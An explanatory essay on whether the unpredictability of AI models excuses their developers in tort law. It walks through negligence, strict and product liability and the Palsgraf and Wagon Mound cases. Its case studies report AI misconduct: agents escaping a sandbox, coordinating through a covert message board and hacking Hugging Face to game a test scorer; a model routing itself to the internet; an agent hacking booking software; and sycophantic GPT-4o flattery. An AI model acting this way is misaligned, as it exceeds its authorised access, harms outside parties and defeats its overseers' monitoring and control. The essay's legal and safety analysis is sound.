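# Does the unpredictability of AI models excuse their developers or count against them? The arguments and the social media precedent

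## The question and the legal terms it turns on

Companies that train large AI models cannot predict everything those models will do. When an unpredicted action injures someone, a court has to decide whether the company must pay. A legislature may also have to decide whether companies should be free to release such models. By August 2026, OpenAI alone faced a dozen lawsuits over harms that people attribute to its chatbot ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. The dispute has widened with the spread of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on websites and other software with little supervision. In Australia, a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer to make room. In a more serious case, described in LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI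 agents broke into the systems of the AI infrastructure company Hugging Face.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, defended AI developers in a Politico podcast interview on 1 May, *Can AI solve the problems it creates?* (2026). He said the developer, meaning the company that trains a model and decides how to release it, is not "in a position to know exactly how their product is being used". De Vynck's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* reports the accompanying argument that nobody should blame an AI company when a criminal uses its technology, just as nobody holds Microsoft liable when a money launderer uses an Excel spreadsheet. Online platforms have long had a comparable protection under Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields them from liability for what their users post.

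Critics reply that if a company cannot predict what its product will do, it should bear the consequences or keep the product off the market. Gabriel Weil of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told De Vynck that final liability should lie with the technology's designers: "You want to make them bear that risk." The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in a written statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before release.

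Sacks accepts some liability for developers. In September 2026, after the head of Anthropic had called for a slowdown in AI development, he told the leading companies to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", in a post quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his view as being that product liability and market pressure already discipline these firms. His two statements are consistent if the first is about criminals who misuse a sound product and the second is about a product that is itself unsafe. But some of the new cases fall in between. The man in Australia asked for something innocent, and the agent, if it did hack, did so without being told to, which no spreadsheet has done.

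### Why a trained model can surprise its developer

Ordinary software consists of instructions that a person wrote. A programmer who builds an oven timer writes a line that switches the oven off after forty minutes, and anyone can read that line to learn what the timer will do. Such programs fail, and large ones fail in ways their authors never expected, but an engineer can usually trace the fault to an instruction and correct it.

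A model has no such line. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes a model as a complex mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs and contains an enormous number of adjustable values. In training, an automated procedure goes through much of the text on the internet, repeatedly adjusting the values until the function predicts that text well. The developer then trains the model further, using narrower data and methods that reward the outputs the developer prefers. The developer chooses the data, the procedure and the rewards, but the procedure sets the values, and nobody can identify one that represents the rule "never leave a stove on".

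A model's output depends on its entire input, including the user's request, the conversation before it, and any web pages or device readings that an agent picks up. A small change of wording can change the result. Many systems also choose each next word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same request can lead to different actions on different days. A model's behaviour is even harder to predict when it can do many kinds of task. An older, narrow model might drive a car or diagnose a disease, and its developer could test it for that one job. The general models that Ramakrishnan discusses write software, answer customers and carry out plans of several steps, and no test programme covers all of that.

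A developer can still sample the inputs, measure how often a model misbehaves and train it to do so less. De Vynck notes that companies have become much better at steering chatbots away from harmful answers, though persistent users still get round the limits. Unpredictability is therefore a matter of degree, and it also matters what the developer failed to predict.

### Four things a developer may fail to foresee

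Suppose a developer trains a model and sells access to it. A smart-home company, the deployer (a business that puts a model to use), builds the model into an agent that controls household appliances. One winter evening a resident tells the agent to have the kitchen warm by morning. At two o'clock the agent switches on the stove. A dishcloth on the hob catches fire, and the fire spreads to the flat next door. The developer says, truthfully, that nobody at the company foresaw this. That statement could mean any of four things.

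- Nobody foresaw the particular output: this agent, this stove, two o'clock on this night. That is certainly true, and it is true of nearly every accident. A car maker does not know which of its cars will crash.
- Nobody foresaw the kind of behaviour, namely that an agent with a goal and control of appliances will sometimes take a dangerous route to the goal. This is a much stronger claim. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a user who tells a model to make money and a model that does so by hacking into bank accounts. Neither user nor developer predicts it, yet they count the possibility as at least arguably foreseeable.
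- Nobody foresaw the use that others would make of the model. Perhaps the deployer connected the agent to an old stove with no automatic cut-off, or an intruder took over the account and told the agent to start a fire. Sacks's remark about Excel belongs here.
- Nobody foresaw the total harm at scale. Suppose that two million homes use the agent and that the error occurs, in any one home, once in a million nights. That makes two unattended stoves a night and about 730 a year.

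The arithmetic in the last case counts against the developer. A company that has measured the error rate can estimate the yearly number of incidents quite well without knowing where the next one will be, much as an insurer can, although the total may be far higher than estimated if a faulty update switches on every stove in the same hour. A developer's ignorance of the single event is therefore very little evidence that it was ignorant of the pattern. If it argues that it could not have predicted this sort of harm, it needs evidence for that claim beyond evidence that it could not have predicted the particular action.

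### The legal terms, applied to the stove

Most of the relevant law is tort law, under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury. Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. A court decides on it after the harm has happened, as it would if the neighbour with the burnt flat sued the developer.

Negligence is liability for harm that a person or company causes by failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan calls it the only sort of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. The neighbour would have to show that a careful developer would have acted differently before release, for instance by testing agents on household devices or making them ask someone who is awake before turning on anything hot. The neighbour loses if the developer took every reasonable precaution. What counts as reasonable depends partly on foreseeability,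 which is whether a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated harm of this kind. The developer's own surprise is therefore not enough to show that the harm was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts also treat a failure to follow industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence.

Under strict liability, the developer must pay for the harm even if it took all reasonable care. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger, whose owner is liable in many jurisdictions for any injuries it causes. The neighbour would still have to prove that the agent caused the fire, but would not have to argue about the developer's testing. However, US courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives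 in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe the courts as quite hesitant to add to that list. Developing the most powerful models might conceivably qualify one day, but an agent that runs kitchen appliances seems unlikely to.

Foreseeability matters even under strict liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, illustrated this in a 2018 column in Communications of the ACM with a hypothetical similar to the stove case. The designers of a hybrid car leave it free to experiment with ways of saving fuel. One car runs more efficiently when it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage, and the fumes kill the household. The designers had considered crashes and empty tanks but not carbon monoxide. Calo writes that even where fault is irrelevant, the plaintiff must show that the defendant could foresee at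 least the category of harm. The stove case meets that test more easily because, although the agent's reasoning was odd, fire from an unattended stove is a familiar category of accident.

Product liability makes a manufacturer answer for harm that a defective product causes, so it focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. The neighbour would probably allege a design defect, meaning a fault in the design itself rather than an error in making one item. The neighbour might say that a design in which the agent asks before it heats anything was available and cheap, and that no household expects its stove to come on while everyone is asleep. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that product liability, which lawyers sometimes call strict, is more accurately called a mixture of strict rules and rules that resemble negligence, in proportions that vary between US states. Some legal systems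 also allow an undiscoverable-risk defence, in which the manufacturer argues that no available scientific knowledge could have revealed the danger.

It is unclear whether the neighbour could use product liability in the United States, because no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, as Ramakrishnan points out. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would settle this by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Constantin reports that standalone software counts as a product under strict liability in the European Union from 9 December 2026.

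Prior restriction, by contrast, is a rule that limits, sets conditions on or forbids an activity before any harm occurs. A regulator might forbid agents from operating heat sources without a person's confirmation, require developers to pass a safety test before release, or ban household agents outright. Such a rule binds the developer whether or not a fire breaks out, but it does not compensate the neighbour if one does.

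### Four answers

People who agree that AI models are unpredictable disagree about whether this excuses their developers. The argument that it does needs a moral premise, roughly that nobody should be held responsible for what they had no way of knowing, and a factual premise, that this developer really had no way of knowing. Its supporters usually add an argument about economic cost. De Vynck reports that industry lobbyists contend strict liability would make innovation hard or impossible for US companies and set the country back in its race with China. If true, this would be a reason to spare developers even if their models were predictable, so it doesn't support the claim that unpredictability excuses them.

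An Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in spring 2026 would partly excuse AI developers for very large harms. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), these include an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does $1 billion of property damage. The bill would protect a developer that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, so one that was merely careless could be protected from liability.

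Another answer is that unpredictability neither excuses developers nor counts against them. The ordinary rules apply, and a jury weighs what the developer could have known along with everything else. Calo told Axios that judges who regard AI as useful to society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is harder than winning under strict liability, particularly while norms of reasonable AI safety are still forming, but Calo expects the negligence standard to push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security. An opaque model does not make fault impossible to prove. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the event without access to the underlying data. A court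 might reason the same way about a stove that comes on at two in the morning.

A third view holds that unpredictability supports liability without fault, because the developer chose to release something it could not predict, profits from the release, and is better placed than anyone else to reduce the danger. Weil argues that if designers carry the risk, they will have all the incentives they need. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) adds an argument about evidence: "Victims can't prove what they can't see", because a few companies hold the records of design and training. This difficulty is serious, but it comes from secrecy and would arise just as much with a predictable model whose developer kept its files closed. The group's remedy is also narrower than its argument. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states,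 would impose strict liability only on developers of the most advanced models and only for catastrophic harms, so it would not cover the burnt flat.

The remaining answer is that unpredictability supports restriction. Russell argues that no one understands how to control systems of general human-level ability, and that the risks include human extinction. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders plans a bill to ban AI companies from developing superintelligence. The case for restriction depends on the premise that the unpredicted harm might be one that no payment could repair, so it hardly applies to harms like a kitchen fire.

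### Why liability and restriction need separate arguments

Liability without fault determines who bears a loss, and restriction determines whether an activity may go ahead, so one is not a milder version of the other. For example, a person may keep a tiger lawfully and still owe compensation to anyone it bites. A regulator may also forbid AI agents to operate stoves, but that ban wouldn't compensate the victims of earlier fires.

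The developer's inability to predict the fire does not by itself show that it should pay for the damage or that it should not have released the agent. The first conclusion also requires a claim about fairness or incentives, such as that the loss should fall on the company that created the risk and not on a neighbour who had no part in it. The second requires a claim that the agent's expected harm outweighed its expected benefit, and some confidence that a regulator can judge that balance. If the agent starts one fire a year but prevents fifty by switching off stoves that people left on, there is a decent case for making its developer pay for the one fire, but almost none for banning the agent.

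The positions reverse when the potential harm is very large. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of damages cannot give a company enough reason to avoid a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Ramakrishnan adds that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their models. He defends negligence as the main basis of tort liability for AI, but concludes that AI urgently needs regulation that applies before harm occurs.

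Sacks instead offers product liability as a reason to do without an approval process. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, objects that this does not follow, since aviation has both regulation and liability and needs both. He is right that it does not follow, because Sacks also needs the premise that liability is enough by itself. People have argued for that premise. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Josh Hawley suggested that regulators are usually captured by the industries they oversee, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Marcus, who was testifying, answered that litigation can take a decade or more.

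van der Merwe and colleagues find something in both points. Many courts in many states are harder to capture than one agency, but most claims settle before they make any new law, and a victim of AI-assisted theft may never learn that AI was involved. If they had to choose, they would probably take regulation, with tort law beside it as a supplement. Hardly any of this turns on whether a model is predictable. Regulatory capture and slow courts would trouble the oversight of an ordinary oven timer too.

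## How much developers can foresee about their models

In the stove example, the developer could predict about 730 incidents a year because it knew how often its agent went wrong. Real developers often don't know this, and ordinary testing will not reveal the rate of rare failures. Developers cannot foresee some failures, but others had appeared in their own records weeks before doing any damage. Both sides of the dispute nonetheless assume that a developer cannot foresee what its model will do.

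### Rare failures and small tests

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10 million conversations. A developer that tests it in 10,000 conversations before release has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure (10,000 divided by 10 million). If the public holds a billion conversations a day with the model, the failure will occur about 100 times a day. As with the stoves, only the total is predictable. If the failures are independent, nearly every day will have between 70 and 130.

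A developer can estimate the total number of failures only if it knows the failure rate, and it learns little about that rate from a test with no failures. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 3,300. At a billion conversations a day, a rate just under that would produce some 300,000 failures daily. To have a 95% chance of catching a one-in-10-million failure by simple trial, the developer would need about 30 million test conversations. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

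Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, found a way to close part of this gap. Ordinary testing records only whether each query passes or fails, so it rarely distinguishes a query with a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing out the bad answer from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, because both normally pass. The researchers instead estimate that chance for every query, either by running the query many times or by measuring the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence. They then look only at the riskiest queries. The highest chance usually rises as the set of queries grows, and it rises regularly enough to extrapolate to larger sets.

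Let *p* be the chance that a query produces the bad output, and let the query's score be ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Let S(ψ) be the share of all queries that score above ψ. For high scores, log S(ψ) is roughly a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. A test of 1,000 queries shows how fast the risk rises between the top 1% and the top 0.1%, and the extended line gives an estimate for the top 0.001%, or one query in 100,000. The chance of at least one bad output in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), which can be high even when no single query is very likely to produce one.

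Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, the figure was 72%. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they give a developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The method also did fairly well at forecasting whether a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, although the researchers caution that such answers may not reflect how a model behaves on open-ended tasks.

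A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is crude, but it may be good enough for deciding whether to release a model. A developer that expects 100 dangerous answers a day and gets 1,000 was still warned. The limits on how far the forecasts extend are more serious. The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but a billion real conversations is five orders of magnitude more than 10,000 test conversations. They think the trend would continue that far, but nobody can easily check. They also assumed that the public would send the same kinds of query as the testers did, but people who are trying to break a model change their approach when one fails.

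### A behaviour nobody thought to test for

Someone also has to identify a behaviour before developers can make this kind of forecast about it. Nobody had done so for emergent misalignment. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models they had fine-tuned to write code with security holes also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, which surprised them. Anyone checking such a model beforehand would have tested its code and had little reason to test its answers to other questions.

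Other researchers have since learned to predict some of the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven, so a fine-tuned model may answer one question badly and another normally. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question before any narrow training, and could predict from the recordings how well it would answer the same question afterwards. They were less successful at preventing the damage. They varied the training schedule but found no strong run in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

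Whether a developer could have foreseen this depends on the date. In 2024, it probably could not have. A developer that fine-tunes a model on dubious material today, and checks only the skill it was training, is ignoring a published result.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had reported in its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week.

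The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy as such. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and was researching related problems, but its release process included no test for it. Given the good results and only vague concerns from testers, it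 released the update. By Sunday 27 April staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to withdraw the update on Monday.

OpenAI writes in the same account that it "can't predict every issue". That is true, but this issue was more foreseeable than the remark suggests. The company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and after the withdrawal it began adding a test for it. The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem, because people tend to approve of a model that flatters them. The decision to launch still had some justification, since testers have vague misgivings about many products that turn out fine, and a company that stopped for each of them would release very little. OpenAI nevertheless called the launch "the wrong call", and has since committed to blocking releases over such misgivings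 even when the quantitative results are good.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

The GPT-4o testers had only an impression to report, but OpenAI's staff had much more than that before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it was measuring how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI ran both as agents in an environment without direct internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products, to measure the most the models could do. On 8 July, agents began to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, gained administrator-level control over part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

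The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

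The first signs came two months earlier. On 8 May, during training, an agent that could not complete its task tried to get round the block on internet access. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another in a service meant only to supply them with software. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team saw both the notes and the forbidden access.

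On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the software service, and it failed. The next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI shut down the compromised service, restricted what agents could do with it, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The escape began a day later, through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

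OpenAI did not notice the escape at first. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their systems. They connected this activity to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, and the company told the public on 21 July. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and had left it unaware of the breach for a week.

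OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Staff found some of these signals later, when they went through the agents' written reasoning in the company's logs. Cheating had increased over the training runs behind the research model, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task. It is unclear whether anyone knew this at the time. But people at OpenAI did see the forbidden internet access in May, the message board in June and the compromised service in July. Responders identified the message board on 27 June, yet the company writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know of it when OpenAI made its repairs in early July.

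OpenAI's main defence is that the breach came from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents in. But the builders of the hacking test had already suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also deliberately trained the research model to persist, and its staff had seen the messages in May.

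Still, known factors can combine in a way that nobody expects, and hindsight makes the alert of 27 June seem clearer than it was at the time. The people on call were watching a test in which OpenAI had told its agents to hack, so an alarm about hacking was partly to be expected. The decision to resume on 7 July is much harder to defend, because responders had discovered two days earlier that the service meant to contain the agents was no longer secure.

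OpenAI also had a tool that could have detected the agent's dangerous actions, but did not use it. In its public coding product, a second model can review an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. When the company ran this reviewer on a sample of records from the incident, it found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. An OpenAI employee told Booth (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026) that the company carefully monitors the agents its staff use internally, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system without monitoring by default.

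Some people had expected trouble of this kind. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, wrote to the broadcaster KQED that the job had included asking what happens when models become good enough to cheat their way through the infrastructure around them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also describes an earlier case at Anthropic. In April a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then built itself a route to the wider internet unprompted. The employee who spoke to Booth said similar incidents at OpenAI had "been happening for a while". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* quotes an OpenAI statement calling the breach "unprecedented". That was true of its scale and of the harm to another company,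 but agents had escaped from tests before.

The evidence on these warnings comes mostly from OpenAI. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, and its remit excluded the incidents during training and OpenAI's investigation of them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text, although METR states that the deletions did not affect its conclusions unless it says otherwise. Still, a company has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on, so OpenAI's admissions are probably accurate, though the list may be incomplete.

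The two accounts disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. METR's investigators found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers, and that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly assumed it would reject improperly obtained answers. Nobody could have predicted that line of reasoning, and informed people were still describing it differently six weeks later. But seeing the danger did not require predicting the agents' reasoning, because on either account, agents that could not pass a test honestly left the test environment to find another way.

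### The official inquiries

On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a letter that the company had been "on notice of the risks". They cited press reports that an agent had left instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls, and that monitoring systems had turned out to be disconnected in earlier tests. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop such tests until it could show that it could run them safely.

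Three states have gone further and demanded documents. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena over what he called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is based on the state's law on deceptive trade practices. California opened an investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, which also mentions reports that a Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier, had served its own subpoena. These subpoenas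 compel OpenAI to hand over the evidence that would settle who at the company knew what in June, but they are not findings against it.

The European inquiry also covers Anthropic, whose agents hacked outside companies too. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was investigating both developers and that lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's AI Act covered this kind of case. As of 6 December, the EU was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could begin this month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

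### Sorting the cases

OpenAI staff had foreseen the kind of failure that reached Hugging Face, in the sense that they had watched it happen on a smaller scale by the end of June. A failure whose rate the developer has measured, as in the stove example, also counts as foreseen.

OpenAI could have foreseen the problem with the GPT-4o update with modest extra effort, by testing for a fault it had already discussed. It could probably also have foreseen the extent of the Hugging Face breach, because a reviewer it already had could have caught the agents early. With more effort, developers can also foresee many rare failures that small tests miss, provided that someone can name the behaviour and the public's queries resemble the testers'. Jones and colleagues have shown that a developer can roughly estimate the risk of these failures with reasonable effort.

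No known method would have revealed the remaining failures. Emergent misalignment was one of these until researchers found it by accident. The flaw that let the agents out in July was arguably another, since neither OpenAI nor the maker of the software knew about it. But engineers can expect a system to have flaws before they know what those flaws are. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to audit systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that this sort of software isolation is "notoriously insecure", and that an environment connected to a download service was never truly sealed. It is for the courts to decide whether such a general expectation is enough to make a harm legally foreseeable.

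Cases move between these classes as knowledge spreads, which at present depends largely on companies choosing to share it. KQED reports that California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to disclose the breach, because the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Any large developer that loses control of an agent in the same way from now on will find it hard to claim that it was surprised.

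A developer that can foresee its agents escaping may still be unable to prevent it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who studied the breach think better security alone will not stop similar incidents as agents improve, and the OpenAI employee told Booth that it is "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". If they are right, the developer has to decide whether the tests are worth running even though agents will sometimes escape, and it cannot excuse that decision by saying it did not know the risk.

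## When failure to foresee a harm excuses in negligence law

Negligence law excuses a developer for a harm that no reasonable developer would have foreseen, but not for one that it merely overlooked. OpenAI could hardly use this excuse for the Hugging Face breach, given what its staff had seen by early July, but other developers will have a stronger case for it.

### The case for the excuse

Suppose the developer of the household agent tested it thoroughly with the best published methods and put sensible limits on what it could do. The agent then starts a fire in a way that no researcher had seen or suggested. It is hard to say what the developer should have done differently, because a company can redesign a product to remove a danger only if it can describe the danger.

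In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the US Supreme Court, set out a principle of liability that excuses a person who "neither did nor could, with due care, have foreseen any harm resulting" (quoted in Abungu, 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). Holmes reasoned that blame requires a chance to do otherwise. Someone who picks up a parcel with no sign that it holds a bomb has not chosen to cause an explosion. Holmes also thought that the loss from an accident should stay where it falls unless there is a good reason to move it. If the developer and the injured person are equally innocent, making the developer pay shifts the loss from one to the other and adds legal costs.

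Many theorists see tort law as corrective justice, a practice that makes wrongdoers repair their wrongs. Huberman discusses autonomous machines in these terms and points out that nobody may be able to trace a machine's harm to a wrongful act by its designer, manufacturer or user, in which case there is no wrong to repair.

Deterrence is another reason to excuse unforeseeable harm. The threat of damages is meant to make people more careful, but it cannot make anyone careful about a danger that nobody can identify. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, uses this point even against strict liability. He argues that a developer who cannot foresee what its model will do can neither take the right precautions nor work out its financial risk.

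Bathaee thinks AI is unusually hard to foresee, partly for technical reasons. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots and agents, may rely on patterns among so many variables that no human could picture them, and it may act faster than anyone can follow. Bathaee concludes that if the creator of such a system cannot foresee its effects, no reasonable person can.

He objects to this result because, he argues, the foreseeability test stops encouraging care and becomes an arbitrary cut-off that protects people for using a system they do not understand. He would make liability for an autonomous system depend on how transparent it was, what limits its creators or users had put on it, and how closely they monitored it.

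But Bathaee moves too quickly from what the creator could foresee to what a reasonable person could foresee. A creator may have failed to foresee a harm because it never looked. The law compares it with a reasonable developer, who would have run whatever tests reasonable care required, so Bathaee's conclusion follows only if the actual developer ran them too. The deterrence argument has a similar gap. Liability cannot make a developer prevent a specific harm it can't foresee, but it can encourage precautions that work against unforeseen harms in general, such as restricting what an agent may control, keeping logs and stopping the agent when it behaves oddly.

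The fairness argument still holds despite both replies. If the developer had also taken the general precautions and the fire had still happened, Holmes's reasoning would apply in full, and negligence law would excuse the developer.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

To win a negligence case in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was both the actual cause and the "proximate cause" of an injury. A breach is the proximate cause if it is connected to the injury closely enough for liability to be fair. Abungu explains that foreseeability can matter to duty, breach and proximate cause. Judges decide whether there was a duty, and juries usually decide breach and proximate cause. A developer that persuades the judge that the harm was too unforeseeable to create a duty therefore wins before a jury hears the case.

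The most famous dispute about this division is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. Railway guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked a package out of his arms. It held fireworks, which exploded, and scales further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. A jury found for her, but the court reversed the verdict. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the railway owed a duty only to people whom the guards could have foreseen endangering, and nothing about the package suggested a danger to someone standing so far away. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that a jury should consider foreseeability when it decides how far liability extends.

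Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the question of duty, but most American states have kept it. Some, including New York, closely examine the facts of the particular case when deciding whether a duty exists. Kentucky abandoned that approach in 2013 because, according to Abungu, its judges had been dismissing too many claims before trial. In a state that follows New York's approach, the developer of the household agent could ask the judge to rule that it owed the neighbour no duty, arguing that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would use a stove to warm a kitchen.

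When a jury considers breach, it asks how risky the defendant's conduct was at the time, regardless of the harm that followed. Abungu takes an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. The damages will be very different, but the drivers are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers. By the same reasoning, a developer that released a badly tested agent was careless even if the agent never does any harm.

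The particular injury matters more at the stage of proximate cause, which English lawyers call remoteness of damage. The leading authority in English law came from a fire in Sydney harbour. In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into the water, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work, made enquiries, concluded that welding was safe and let it resume. Molten metal then set fire to floating cotton waste, which lit the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

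Under an earlier rule, a careless defendant had to pay for every direct consequence of its carelessness. In 1961 the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, limited liability to foreseeable harm. The defendants in that case had spilled furnace oil into the water near a wharf. They could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf's slipways, but the trial judge had found that they could not reasonably have known it would burn when spread on water. They therefore did not have to pay for the fire.

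A second case about the same fire, which the Privy Council decided in 1966, had the opposite result. This time the owners of two ships at the wharf sued. In the first case, the wharf's owners had little reason to argue that a fire was foreseeable, since their own men had gone on welding above the oil. The shipowners did not have that problem, and the judge in their case found that a ship's engineer would have known of a slight possibility that the oil would catch fire. The Privy Council held that this was enough, because a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk of serious damage when avoiding it costs nothing. The two cases reached different conclusions about foreseeability partly because the parties had proved different things. Whether a court finds an AI model's behaviour foreseeable will likewise depend on which experts testify and which internal documents the plaintiff obtains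 from the developer.

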